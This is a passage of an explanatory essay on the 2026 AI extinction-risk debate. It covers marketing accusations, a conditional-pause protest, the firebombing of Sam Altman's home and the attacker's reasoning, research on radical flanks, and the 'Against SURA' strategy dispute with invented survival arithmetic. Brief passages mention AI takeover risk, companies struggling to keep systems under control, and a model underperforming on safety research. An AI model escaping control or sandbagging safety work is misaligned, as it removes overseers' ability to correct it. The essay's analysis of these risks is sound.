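After the extinction statement in 2023, some people suspected AI companies of issuing warnings to sell their products, and the suspicion returned in 2026. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model that spring because of the model's hacking ability, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing". Soon afterward OpenAI released a security tool and restricted access to that too. Fast Company doubted that such warnings were good for business, given how unpopular AI had become.

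Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* goes further and calls the warnings a massive failure if they were meant as marketing. Politicians had responded with hearings and calls to pause when both companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares. The article also describes the forecasts as guesswork with a percentage attached. It notes that whistleblowers may benefit from speaking out, since they can expect podcast appearances, book deals and job offers. These incentives are a reason to check their claims, but they don't make the claims false.

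A subtler version of the charge is that a slowdown would benefit whoever is ahead. The Soviet Union refused a partial nuclear freeze in 1964 for a similar reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that competition was making AI more dangerous, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when it proposed that everyone slow down. He concluded that the industry should not be allowed to regulate itself, so his distrust of Amodei's motives led him to want stronger rules rather than dismiss the danger.

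Samrat X and Sharma argue that a self-interested warning can still be true. They think the executives may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also kill everyone.

Mowshowitz disputes the charge that the warnings are a sales campaign. If the companies wanted the public to be afraid, he argues, they would encourage employees to talk about extinction, but they discourage it, and the most worried employees feel they have to resign before they can speak. This is good evidence against the charge, but weaker evidence against the idea that a company wants to choose the wording itself. Amodei can describe a danger and present Anthropic's plan as the remedy in the same essay, while an employee who says the company is gambling with people's lives doesn't reassure customers and investors in this way.

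## Protest and the attack on Sam Altman's home

On 21 March 2026, almost six months before Amodei called for slower progress, protesters rallied outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to ask him for a more definite promise, then marched to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. The organizers' event page (Stop The AI Race, 2026) lists a single demand, that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development if every other laboratory does the same. Independent auditors would check that the companies complied.

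The march was small compared with the nuclear freeze rally of 1982, which drew at least 750,000 people. The event page lists 189 attendees, and Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reports nearly 200, including academics and former employees of AI companies. A local television report, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI as White* (Campbell, 2026), mentions only "dozens". According to the technology site Futurism, Michaël Trazzi, one of the organizers, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, and he may be right.

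### A promise to stop if everyone else does

The demand suits companies that fear being the only one to stop. In the two-developer game described earlier, both developers race when the risk of catastrophe is low, although both would do better by pausing together. If conditional promises were binding, neither could race against a paused rival, so both would choose to pause even at that low risk.

The conditional pause depends on the promises being binding. Trazzi told Campbell's station that once everyone had agreed to it, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI". But a company that doubts the enforcement could sign and keep training in secret. The auditors therefore matter at least as much as the signatures, and the companies would need to give them access before the pause began.

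The condition also gives every laboratory a veto. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of six major laboratories independently had an 80% chance of joining, all six would join only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If one refused, the other five could go on racing without breaking their promises. A chief executive therefore risks little by making the promise, which makes it easier to obtain but weaker evidence of what he would do.

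Still, the wording attracted people whom a vaguer protest would have put off. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), who joined a second march on 11 July, writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, but was impressed by the "elegance" of the demand.

The organizers also claim some progress with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At a protest in September 2025, they asked him for a conditional pause. They report that at the World Economic Forum in Davos the following January, he said he would be open to one. Nobody has shown that the protest changed his mind, and saying he is open to a pause doesn't commit him to one.

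Some of the same people had already tried a more drastic protest. In September 2025, Trazzi went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office, while Guido Reichstadter went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic. Hunger strikers show that they believe there is an emergency, but they bear the physical harm themselves. Their protest is also hard to dismiss as marketing. Neither company stopped its work in response, and Reichstadter was back outside Anthropic for the March protest.

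### The firebomb

In the sworn statement *Criminal Complaint* (2026), FBI agent Villalobos writes that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses owned by Sam Altman at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m., according to the statement, Moreno-Gama struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt at either place.

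He was also carrying a document in three parts. The first, "Your Last Warning", stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be executives, board members and investors of AI companies. The second was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama had apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. One passage said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was sincere.

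If the document is the suspect's, fear of extinction was part of his motive. His lawyers and parents say he was also mentally ill. Rodríguez (2026) reports in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* that his public defender said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. Both explanations can be true, since an illness can make someone act on a fear that many healthy people share. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026) reports that Altman suggested the suspect was also influenced by a critical profile of Altman that The New Yorker published the week of the attack. There is no public evidence that the suspect had read it.

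Moreno-Gama's connection to organized protest was slight. PauseAI said he had no role in the group but had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), he posted about 34 messages there. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, but one had been flagged as "ambiguous". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes him writing in early December that it was "time to actually act". A moderator replied that the group would ban him if he called for violence. After the attack, PauseAI removed him from the forum and said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

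Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) describes how the attack drew attention to both groups, although both condemned it and said that the suspect had never been a member. Two days after the attack, police arrested two people after someone fired a gun near Altman's home. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) treats this as a separate incident, and the two people arrested reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, so the gunfire is not evidence about fear of extinction.

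California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, charges that carry between 19 years and life in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer had earlier called the case "a property crime at best", as Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports. He also faces two federal charges, attempted destruction of property, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, with a maximum of 10, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The federal definition of a firearm includes firebombs. The federal prosecutor said he would treat the attack as domestic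 terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of standing trial, but the defense was not pursuing this for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors have to show they have enough evidence for a trial. As of July, no court had decided whether he was guilty.

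### Whether warnings of extinction license violence

Some people think attacks like this follow from the warnings themselves. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how an attacker might reason that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and that certain people, whose names and addresses are easy to find, are trying to build it. Most people would say it is right to sacrifice one person to save many, so burning down a chief executive's house might seem to the attacker like the lesser evil.

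Very few people who accept the first premise act this way. In David Shor's autumn poll, 64% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival. If the respondents were representative, about 170 million American adults believe this, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. But a mass campaign also reaches unusual people. If one in ten million of the people it convinced became violent, convincing 50 million more people would produce five attackers, and opponents could use even one of them to discredit the cause.

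One reply is that a true warning is not incitement. American law makes roughly this distinction. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in Brandenburg v. Ohio, the government may punish speech as incitement only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Someone who says that AI may kill everyone, even in the most frightening terms, is not asking anyone to break the law. Severity and requested action are separate items among the five features of a warning, so a speaker can describe an extreme danger and ask people only to write to a senator.

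John Sherman, an activist who became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time, came much closer to advocating violence. He said on a podcast that the right response to the AI race would be to go to the country's AI laboratories and "burn them down". The Center for AI Safety, which had hired him to run its public engagement, parted ways with him a little over two weeks after he started. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want the laboratories shut down. Yudkowsky's article proposed that governments use force to uphold an international agreement, including airstrikes on rogue data centers. A careless reader could confuse this with the very different idea of private citizens deciding whom to attack.

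The legal distinction is not a full answer to an argument about consequences, since a speaker can foresee that a lawful and honest warning will lead some listener to violence. It does show that she can control whether she exaggerates and whether she says which actions she rejects. An honest probability alone would not prevent violence, because someone willing to kill to save eight billion people may also be willing to kill for a 10% chance of saving them.

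The attacker's reasoning fails more clearly in its unstated assumption that the violence would reduce the danger. If Altman had died, OpenAI would have appointed someone else, and its rivals would have continued in the meantime. In the two-developer game, one developer racing is enough to create the full risk. An attack also gives companies a reason to become more secretive, which would make a pause harder to verify. OpenAI did stop some of its work later in the year, but it cited incidents involving its own models.

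Intimidation sometimes hurts its targets. In Britain in the early 2000s, animal rights activists threatened and attacked people connected with Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company, and its bank and several investors abandoned it. But the company survived with help from the government, Parliament passed new laws against such campaigns, and courts sent the organizers to prison. Other laboratories continued testing on animals. A similar campaign may therefore weaken one AI company without bringing about a pause, which requires all of them to stop.

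Another reply is that organized politics gives frightened people something lawful to do. *Transformer* points to climate activists, who have told the public for decades that the stakes are existential, without the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such messages reliably radicalized people. This is some evidence that mass alarm can stay peaceful, but it doesn't show that organizing kept it peaceful. Climate campaigners have also seldom claimed that everyone will die within a few years.

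Moreno-Gama had such an outlet. He could talk to PauseAI's supporters for two years, and his lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. But he sent only 34 messages in that time, so he may never have been much involved. A local group that met every week might have given him more to do, and its members might have noticed that he was unwell.

*Transformer* goes further and suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of a technical community "sounding the alarm before building a broadly-appealing coalition". It urges campaigners to join forces with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centers, to turn anxiety into votes. The small turnout in March supports the claim that warnings of extinction alone draw few people to protests, and the message tests described earlier also support it.

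It is less clear that a broader coalition would have prevented the attack. According to the same article, people in AI safety quickly condemned it, while many people outside the field celebrated it online, and one asked where to contribute to a bail fund. These comments aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that a larger movement would include more people who approve of violence against executives. Its leaders would also have less control over what supporters said. The commentator Anton Leicht has a different objection, that a popular movement might drop extinction from its demands and waste the experts' credibility. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whichever groups turn up.

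### What radical tactics do to moderate groups

Extreme groups can raise or lower support for moderate groups in the same movement, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. The sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg tested it in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, and also read about another group in the same movement, whose methods varied.

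Support for the moderate group was higher when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. Radical goals did not have this effect. According to the researchers, participants identified more with the moderate group because a group that holds peaceful marches looks reasonable next to one that destroys property.

A study of real protests found something similar. In November 2022, supporters of the British group Just Stop Oil stopped traffic on the M25, London's orbital motorway, over several days by climbing structures above it. Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organization, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

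The increase equals about 37 people in the sample, and the survey had no comparison group of people who missed the news. The United Nations climate summit in Egypt, which opened the same week, may have contributed to the increase. The survey also concerned blocked roads rather than attempts to kill anyone.

Radicals fare much worse in experiments that measure support for the radicals themselves. In 2018 Simpson, Willer and Feinberg had 800 people read about a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters, and varied which side was violent. Violence by the anti-racists reduced support for them and increased support for the white nationalists. Violence by the white nationalists made little difference, probably because few participants supported them to begin with. In 2020 Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments on extreme protest actions, such as vandalism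 and blocking highways. The actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments, and for its central cause in five.

Evidence from elections also suggests that violence can help a movement's opponents. The political scientist Omar Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets, to estimate the effect of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. He concluded that violent protest moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans in that year's presidential election.

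A moderate group can gain while its cause loses, so these findings don't necessarily conflict. Which effect matters more for AI may depend on whether the public can tell the groups apart. Most British adults knew that Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil were different groups. Few Americans could distinguish PauseAI from Stop AI, and many first heard of either group in reports about a firebombing. People who don't know of a moderate group may associate the attacker with everyone who warns about extinction.

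The positive result applies more naturally to the hunger strikers and marchers. A senator who proposes independent audits looks moderate compared with someone who refuses food until a company stops. This could help pass an audit law, but campaigners for a pause would gain only if another group made a pause look moderate too.

No published study appears to have tested whether AI protest groups or the attack on Altman's home changed support for a pause. About five months after the attack, Shor found that large majorities in both parties supported government action on AI, so the attack evidently did not destroy support for the cause. But by then the public had also heard about the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, which could have hidden any drop in support caused by the attack.

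## Whether to tell safety-minded developers to stop alone

The marchers in San Francisco asked each AI company to stop if all the others did. By the autumn of 2026, some people wanted the companies that took the danger most seriously to stop whether or not anyone else did, and wanted worried employees to resign and explain why publicly. Scott Alexander named this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and opposed it in a post called "Against SURA".

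Alexander breaks SURA into three demands. A safety-minded company must stop even if it expects its rivals to carry on. Its worried employees should quit, whether they work on making models more capable or safer, and even if they think their employer is better than its competitors. And a country that recognizes the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for other countries. He mainly objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. In the two-developer game described earlier, one developer racing is enough to create the full risk, which supports his objection.

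### A global pause or a safer race

Alexander sorts the available strategies into two groups. Plan A covers everything that aims at a global pause, and Plan C covers everything else. The clearest short summary of Plan C comes from a critic, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes it roughly like this:

1. Safety-minded companies race, and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
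2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves, unless only one such company is left.
3. They spend their lead on making one AI system as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

In the third step, Alexander hopes researchers can get by on a series of imperfect methods, without expecting a complete theory of alignment, until AI systems can take over the safety research. A small lead might then grow into a large one, because a trustworthy AI system could help with everything else.

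Alexander still prefers Plan A. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply to Buterin, in which his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But he thinks Plan A will probably fail and that people should therefore also prepare for Plan C. An earlier forum post, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, objected to sorting people into camps for and against racing and proposed describing plans instead. That approach suits Alexander better, because he supports a pause while preparing for its failure.

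He thinks some actions that help Plan A damage Plan C. Plan A needs a worried public, well-informed politicians and ways to verify compliance. Plan C needs people who care about safety to work at the leading companies and influence them. Suppose a respected alignment researcher resigns and gives interviews about extinction. Her interviews may help Plan A, but her former team loses her work, and the company has one fewer person arguing for caution. If many people do the same, the companies that stay at the frontier will be the ones that care least about safety.

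How much this matters depends partly on how well Plan A could work. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg 2026) describes a report in which a working group led by Will Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday argues that a pause of at least a decade is feasible. Chip makers would stop producing chips that can train advanced models, and most or all of the existing ones would gradually go out of use. New chips would run approved models efficiently but would be impractical for training frontier models, even if someone stole them. This might also reduce the sudden jump in progress that critics expect at the end of a pause. But the group assumes that world leaders already want to pause, provided the others do too or they could detect cheating in time. Alarm is supposed to create that willingness, so the report supports the value of a pause but doesn't show that alarm can bring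 one about.

### What a resignation gains and costs

Zvi Mowshowitz replied that people who quit major AI companies while raising the alarm obviously do raise awareness. The best evidence is that AI became sharply more salient after Jacob Coxon resigned. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* treats that resignation as a tipping point. Coxon had also worked on training models, so his departure probably set safety research back very little.

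Both facts limit what his case can show about later resignations. Reporters will probably give the twentieth resignation less attention than the first, but the twentieth alignment researcher to leave may be as hard to replace as the first. SURA, as Alexander describes it, does not distinguish alignment researchers from capabilities researchers. A campaign that asked only capabilities researchers to quit would avoid much of the damage he fears.

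Mowshowitz accepts that Plan C would suffer if everyone carried out SURA in full, but he thinks it is unclear whether one more person following it would help or hurt Plan C. He expects reasonable versions of the strategy to help even Plan C. For example, a resignation may frighten the remaining managers into listening to their safety staff. He also denies that the community agrees on SURA. He thinks few people want to rely on it with no fallback, which would mean Alexander is arguing against a small group.

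Alexander has more faith in persuasion from inside, and in an earlier comment on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it almost trivially true that AI companies are open to persuasion, since they already have alignment teams and presumably hold meetings to decide those teams' budgets. Only current employees can argue for more money at those meetings. But staying doesn't guarantee influence. *AI #189* mentions that OpenAI fired three safety employees in early October. A company that is losing a race also has less to give its safety team.

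### Whether a careful racer is different

Buterin thinks Plan C is hard to tell apart from ordinary racing. An American technologist who wants his country to dominate AI and a researcher who wants to save the world both conclude that AI is dangerous, that their own side is good, and that their side should therefore go faster. Buterin applies a test he says he learned from Alexander's essays of the 2010s: act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. If every company judged itself the careful one and followed Plan C, they would create the race that Plan C is meant to help the world survive.

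This is a moral argument, but it also includes a prediction. The founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, expected to be more careful than their competitors, and each new company added another competitor to the race.

Alexander answered Buterin that a person can hate war and still not ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert, or want a world without nuclear weapons and still not want one country to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. In one of Pace's analogies, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a second militia arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second militia or arrest it too.

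Each set of analogies rests on a different answer to the practical dispute over whether anyone can make both sides stop. Nobody can in Alexander's examples, so the good side has to keep fighting, but Pace's Mexican government can deal with both militias. Whether AI companies are more like the armies or the militias depends on whether governments can be brought to act, and so on how likely Plan A is. In Pace's examples, a victory by the careful side would also be dangerous. Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to destroy Ukraine if it wins, but a careful AI company might still lose control of what it builds.

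### How likely a safer race is to work

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks Plan C is very unlikely to work. He told Alexander it was "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander had put the chance that a really good version of Plan C works at more than 90%. He started from his overall 25% estimate of doom and reasoned that a really good Plan C would be much better than the situation he expected, reducing the risk to a little less than half that. His estimate therefore depends on his general optimism and is not independent evidence that six months would be enough.

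Habryka's incredulity isn't evidence either, but Mowshowitz describes several ways the plan could fail. Imperfect methods might fail before AI could take over the research. The companies might carry out a good plan badly. Even if somebody built an AI that did what people wanted, nobody has agreed on what it should do with its power. *AI #194* adds that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks. That is discouraging for a plan that relies on AI to do such research, although a later model might do better.

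People who know the industry well still disagree widely. In *The Curve Bends You*, his account of a conference on AI that autumn, Mowshowitz reports that some people still gave this approach a solid chance of working, with perhaps a 10% chance of killing everyone, while others considered it "probably suicidal". He also found the companies terrified that progress was too fast for them to manage even the first step, keeping today's systems under control.

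People also disagree about whether a careful company adds more to safety than to the danger. In a discussion under a post by Mikhail Samin, one commenter argued that the world spends $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities, so a company that puts the same effort into both speeds up safety more. The commenter gave no source for these figures. If they are right, an extra billion dollars for each would multiply safety spending by 11 and raise capabilities spending by 0.5%. The reply was that alignment is a much harder problem, on which 22 years of work had produced little, and that its results often help capabilities as well. Safety spending can grow elevenfold without progress growing as much, so the first argument needs some evidence that a lack of money is holding safety research back.

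Plan C also assumes that the careful company must be first. Dario Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy differently, as a "race to the top": showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei admits a company can follow this strategy from second place. If so, Anthropic could slow down considerably and keep much of its good influence, though it would give up the lead that the third step of Plan C depends on.

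### When a campaign is worth its damage to Plan C

The dispute is easier to follow as arithmetic. Let *a* be the chance of a global pause without a SURA campaign and *b* the chance with one. Let *S* be the chance that humanity survives if there is a pause, and *T* the chance if there isn't. Suppose the campaign also lowers *T* by *d* because it weakens the careful companies.

survival without the campaign = aS + (1 − a)T

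survival with the campaign = bS + (1 − b)(T − d)

The campaign raises the overall chance of survival if

d < (b − a)(S − T)/(1 − b)

Suppose that the campaign raises the chance of a pause from 5% to 10%, and that a pause gives a 90% chance of survival. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Survival without a pause (T) | Largest tolerable fall in T | Change in overall survival if the campaign lowers T by 2 points |
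|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.8 points | −1.1 points |
| 50% | 2.2 points | +0.2 points |
| 10% | 4.4 points | +2.2 points |

The people in the first and last rows both expect the campaign to add five percentage points to the chance of a pause and to take two from the chance of surviving without one. But the optimist should oppose the campaign and the pessimist should support it, because the optimist thinks a pause would add only 15 points to the chance of survival, while the pessimist thinks it would add 80. Their disagreement is only about alignment, so better polling or more experiments on messages could not settle it.

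Alexander's estimate is close to the first row. If a pause has a 5% chance and would give 90% survival, his overall doom estimate of 25% implies that T is about 74%. At the other extreme, Seth Herd describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, as putting doom at about 99% and trying to shut down AI research even though it expects to fail. This baffled Herd until he saw it as the "least-doomed strategy" available to people with those beliefs. The formula supports this view, because when T is 1%, the tolerable loss is 4.9 points. That is more than T itself, so the campaign would be worthwhile even if it destroyed every chance of surviving without a pause.

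Pessimism has this effect only if a pause would help. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible, and puts the chance of survival at 10% without a pause and 15% with one, can tolerate a loss of only 0.3 points. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* questions whether slowing AI down would help in this way. It finds only one proposal with a definite mechanism, Yudkowsky's idea of waiting until people find ways to make humans more intelligent. If this doubt is justified, S is hardly higher than T and there is little reason to damage anything for the sake of a pause.

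### Lost research, lost credibility and backlash

Lost research affects the sum through *d*. Suppose the optimist thinks that safety work at the careful companies accounts for 10 of her 75 points. The campaign is then worthwhile only if it eliminates less than about a twelfth of that work. If the pessimist credits the same work with 5 of his 10 points, the campaign could eliminate almost nine tenths of it and still be worthwhile. Resignations are the most direct way to lose research, and exhaustion from prolonged alarm may add to the loss.

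The campaign may also slow a careful company's capabilities work, which could make *d* smaller or even negative. Rivals copy the leader's methods and race to match its products, so they may slow down a little if the leader does. If the campaign raises T, anyone who wants a pause should support it. Mowshowitz's uncertainty about the marginal effect matters so much because the optimist's verdict changes if *d* is half a point instead of two, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

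Lost credibility mostly affects *b*, which covers the chance of a pause at any time before it is too late. A campaign might make an early pause eight percentage points more likely but, if its forecasts prove wrong, make a later one five points less likely. The net gain would then be three points. With *b* at 8%, the optimist can tolerate a loss of 0.5 points and the pessimist 2.6.

That loss may come soon. After METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in November on how fast AI was accelerating AI research, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his baseline scenario for an "intelligence explosion" to 2027. The researcher Paul Christiano said there was a material risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months. According to *AI #194*, some critics were already preparing to call people like them discredited if 2027 passed without such an event. Mowshowitz thinks they should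 lose some credibility in that case, about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others gave him almost none.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a listener trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a 30% chance of upheaval in 2027 while the other gives 1%. If the year passes quietly, the listener should still give the first forecaster a 41% chance of being the better one (0.70 ÷ 1.69). Had the first forecaster said 90%, that chance would be only 9%. A campaign that makes honest forecasts can therefore keep its credibility with careful listeners after a quiet year, though less careful ones may remember only that nothing happened.

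Finally, the campaign may make a pause less likely. The resignations may encourage attacks on everyone connected with AI safety, which could turn one party against the idea of a pause. If *b* is 3% instead of 10%, the tolerable loss becomes negative, so the campaign is worthwhile only if it raises T by at least 0.3 points for the optimist or 1.6 for the pessimist. Pessimists therefore have more reason to worry about backlash, even though they also have the most reason to campaign for a pause.

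### Stopping for a while

Much of the loss Alexander fears comes from a permanent stop, and Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of the proposal. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and later works with others to tighten the definition. Its researchers move to alignment or products instead of losing their jobs. If nobody else pauses, the company resumes training.

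If a company with a six-month lead stopped for two months while its rivals carried on, it would still be about four months ahead, and its alignment team would have grown in the meantime. The optimist might accept losing those two months even for a small increase in the chance of a coordinated pause. But the pause has to persuade others, and they need to know that it happened.

Anthropic's delay of its next model shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify a unilateral pause. According to *AI #197*, the delay was the most substantial of the unilateral steps described in Amodei's second essay. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or can check when training starts in January. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had also listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. The skeptic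 concludes that the delay was probably real, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but that Anthropic alone controls the dates.

A pause that rivals can't see costs a developer time without making agreement much more likely, because rivals can't respond to it. Making a pause visible is easier than resolving the disagreement about alignment. Evaluators inside the company could confirm the dates of the pause, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on AI risk, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping laboratories inspect one another.

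### Treating a 1% risk like a 99% risk

In the 2023 exchange about calmness, one commenter thought uncertainty about AI doom was a reason to stay calm. Another replied that even a 1% chance of doom should be treated like a 99% chance. If that were right, optimists and pessimists should do the same thing, so their differences would hardly matter.

It is right about cheap precautions. Suppose a response removes a share *f* of the risk from AI but has its own chance *r* of causing a comparable disaster. Leaving aside its other costs, it is worthwhile roughly when the risk from AI is above r/f. These figures are invented too:

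| Response | Share of AI risk removed | Its own risk of disaster | AI risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of AI companies | 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| A long worldwide pause | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Attacking a rival power's data centers | 80% | 20% | 25% |

All three are justified if the risk is 99%, but only the audits are if it is 1%. Habryka told Alexander that a country should obviously be willing to risk war if a foreign laboratory was working toward superintelligence. That makes sense given Habryka's estimate of the danger, but it would be reckless if the risk were 1%.

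People disagree more about the risk of a pause than about the risk of a war. *Alignment to Evil* warns that governments would run any shutdown, and that authoritarians could then capture the project that was supposed to build safe AI, leading to dystopia as well as extinction. The technologist Ramez Naam, who wants many people to have access to powerful AI, similarly warns in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that the proposed remedies are themselves a risk factor for totalitarianism. He says he would reconsider if he came to believe that an AI model by itself posed a material risk of extinction, so he too is weighing the danger of AI against the danger of the response. Grace, who thinks regulating too much is a far smaller danger than regulating too little, would presumably accept a pause at a lower level of risk than Naam.

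Another LessWrong commenter made the more moderate claim that the difference between a 5% and a 50% chance of doom has little effect on policy. In the table, this is true of audits and a pause, which are justified at both figures, but not of the attack.

It is not true of SURA either. With a 1% risk of doom, T is 99%, and even a pause that removed all the risk could add only one percentage point. A campaign that doubled the chance of such a pause from 5% to 10% would increase the overall risk if it lowered T by more than 0.06 points, and a few resignations from a key team might do that. With a 99% risk and the same pause, the campaign would reduce the overall risk even if it eliminated all the benefit of Plan C.
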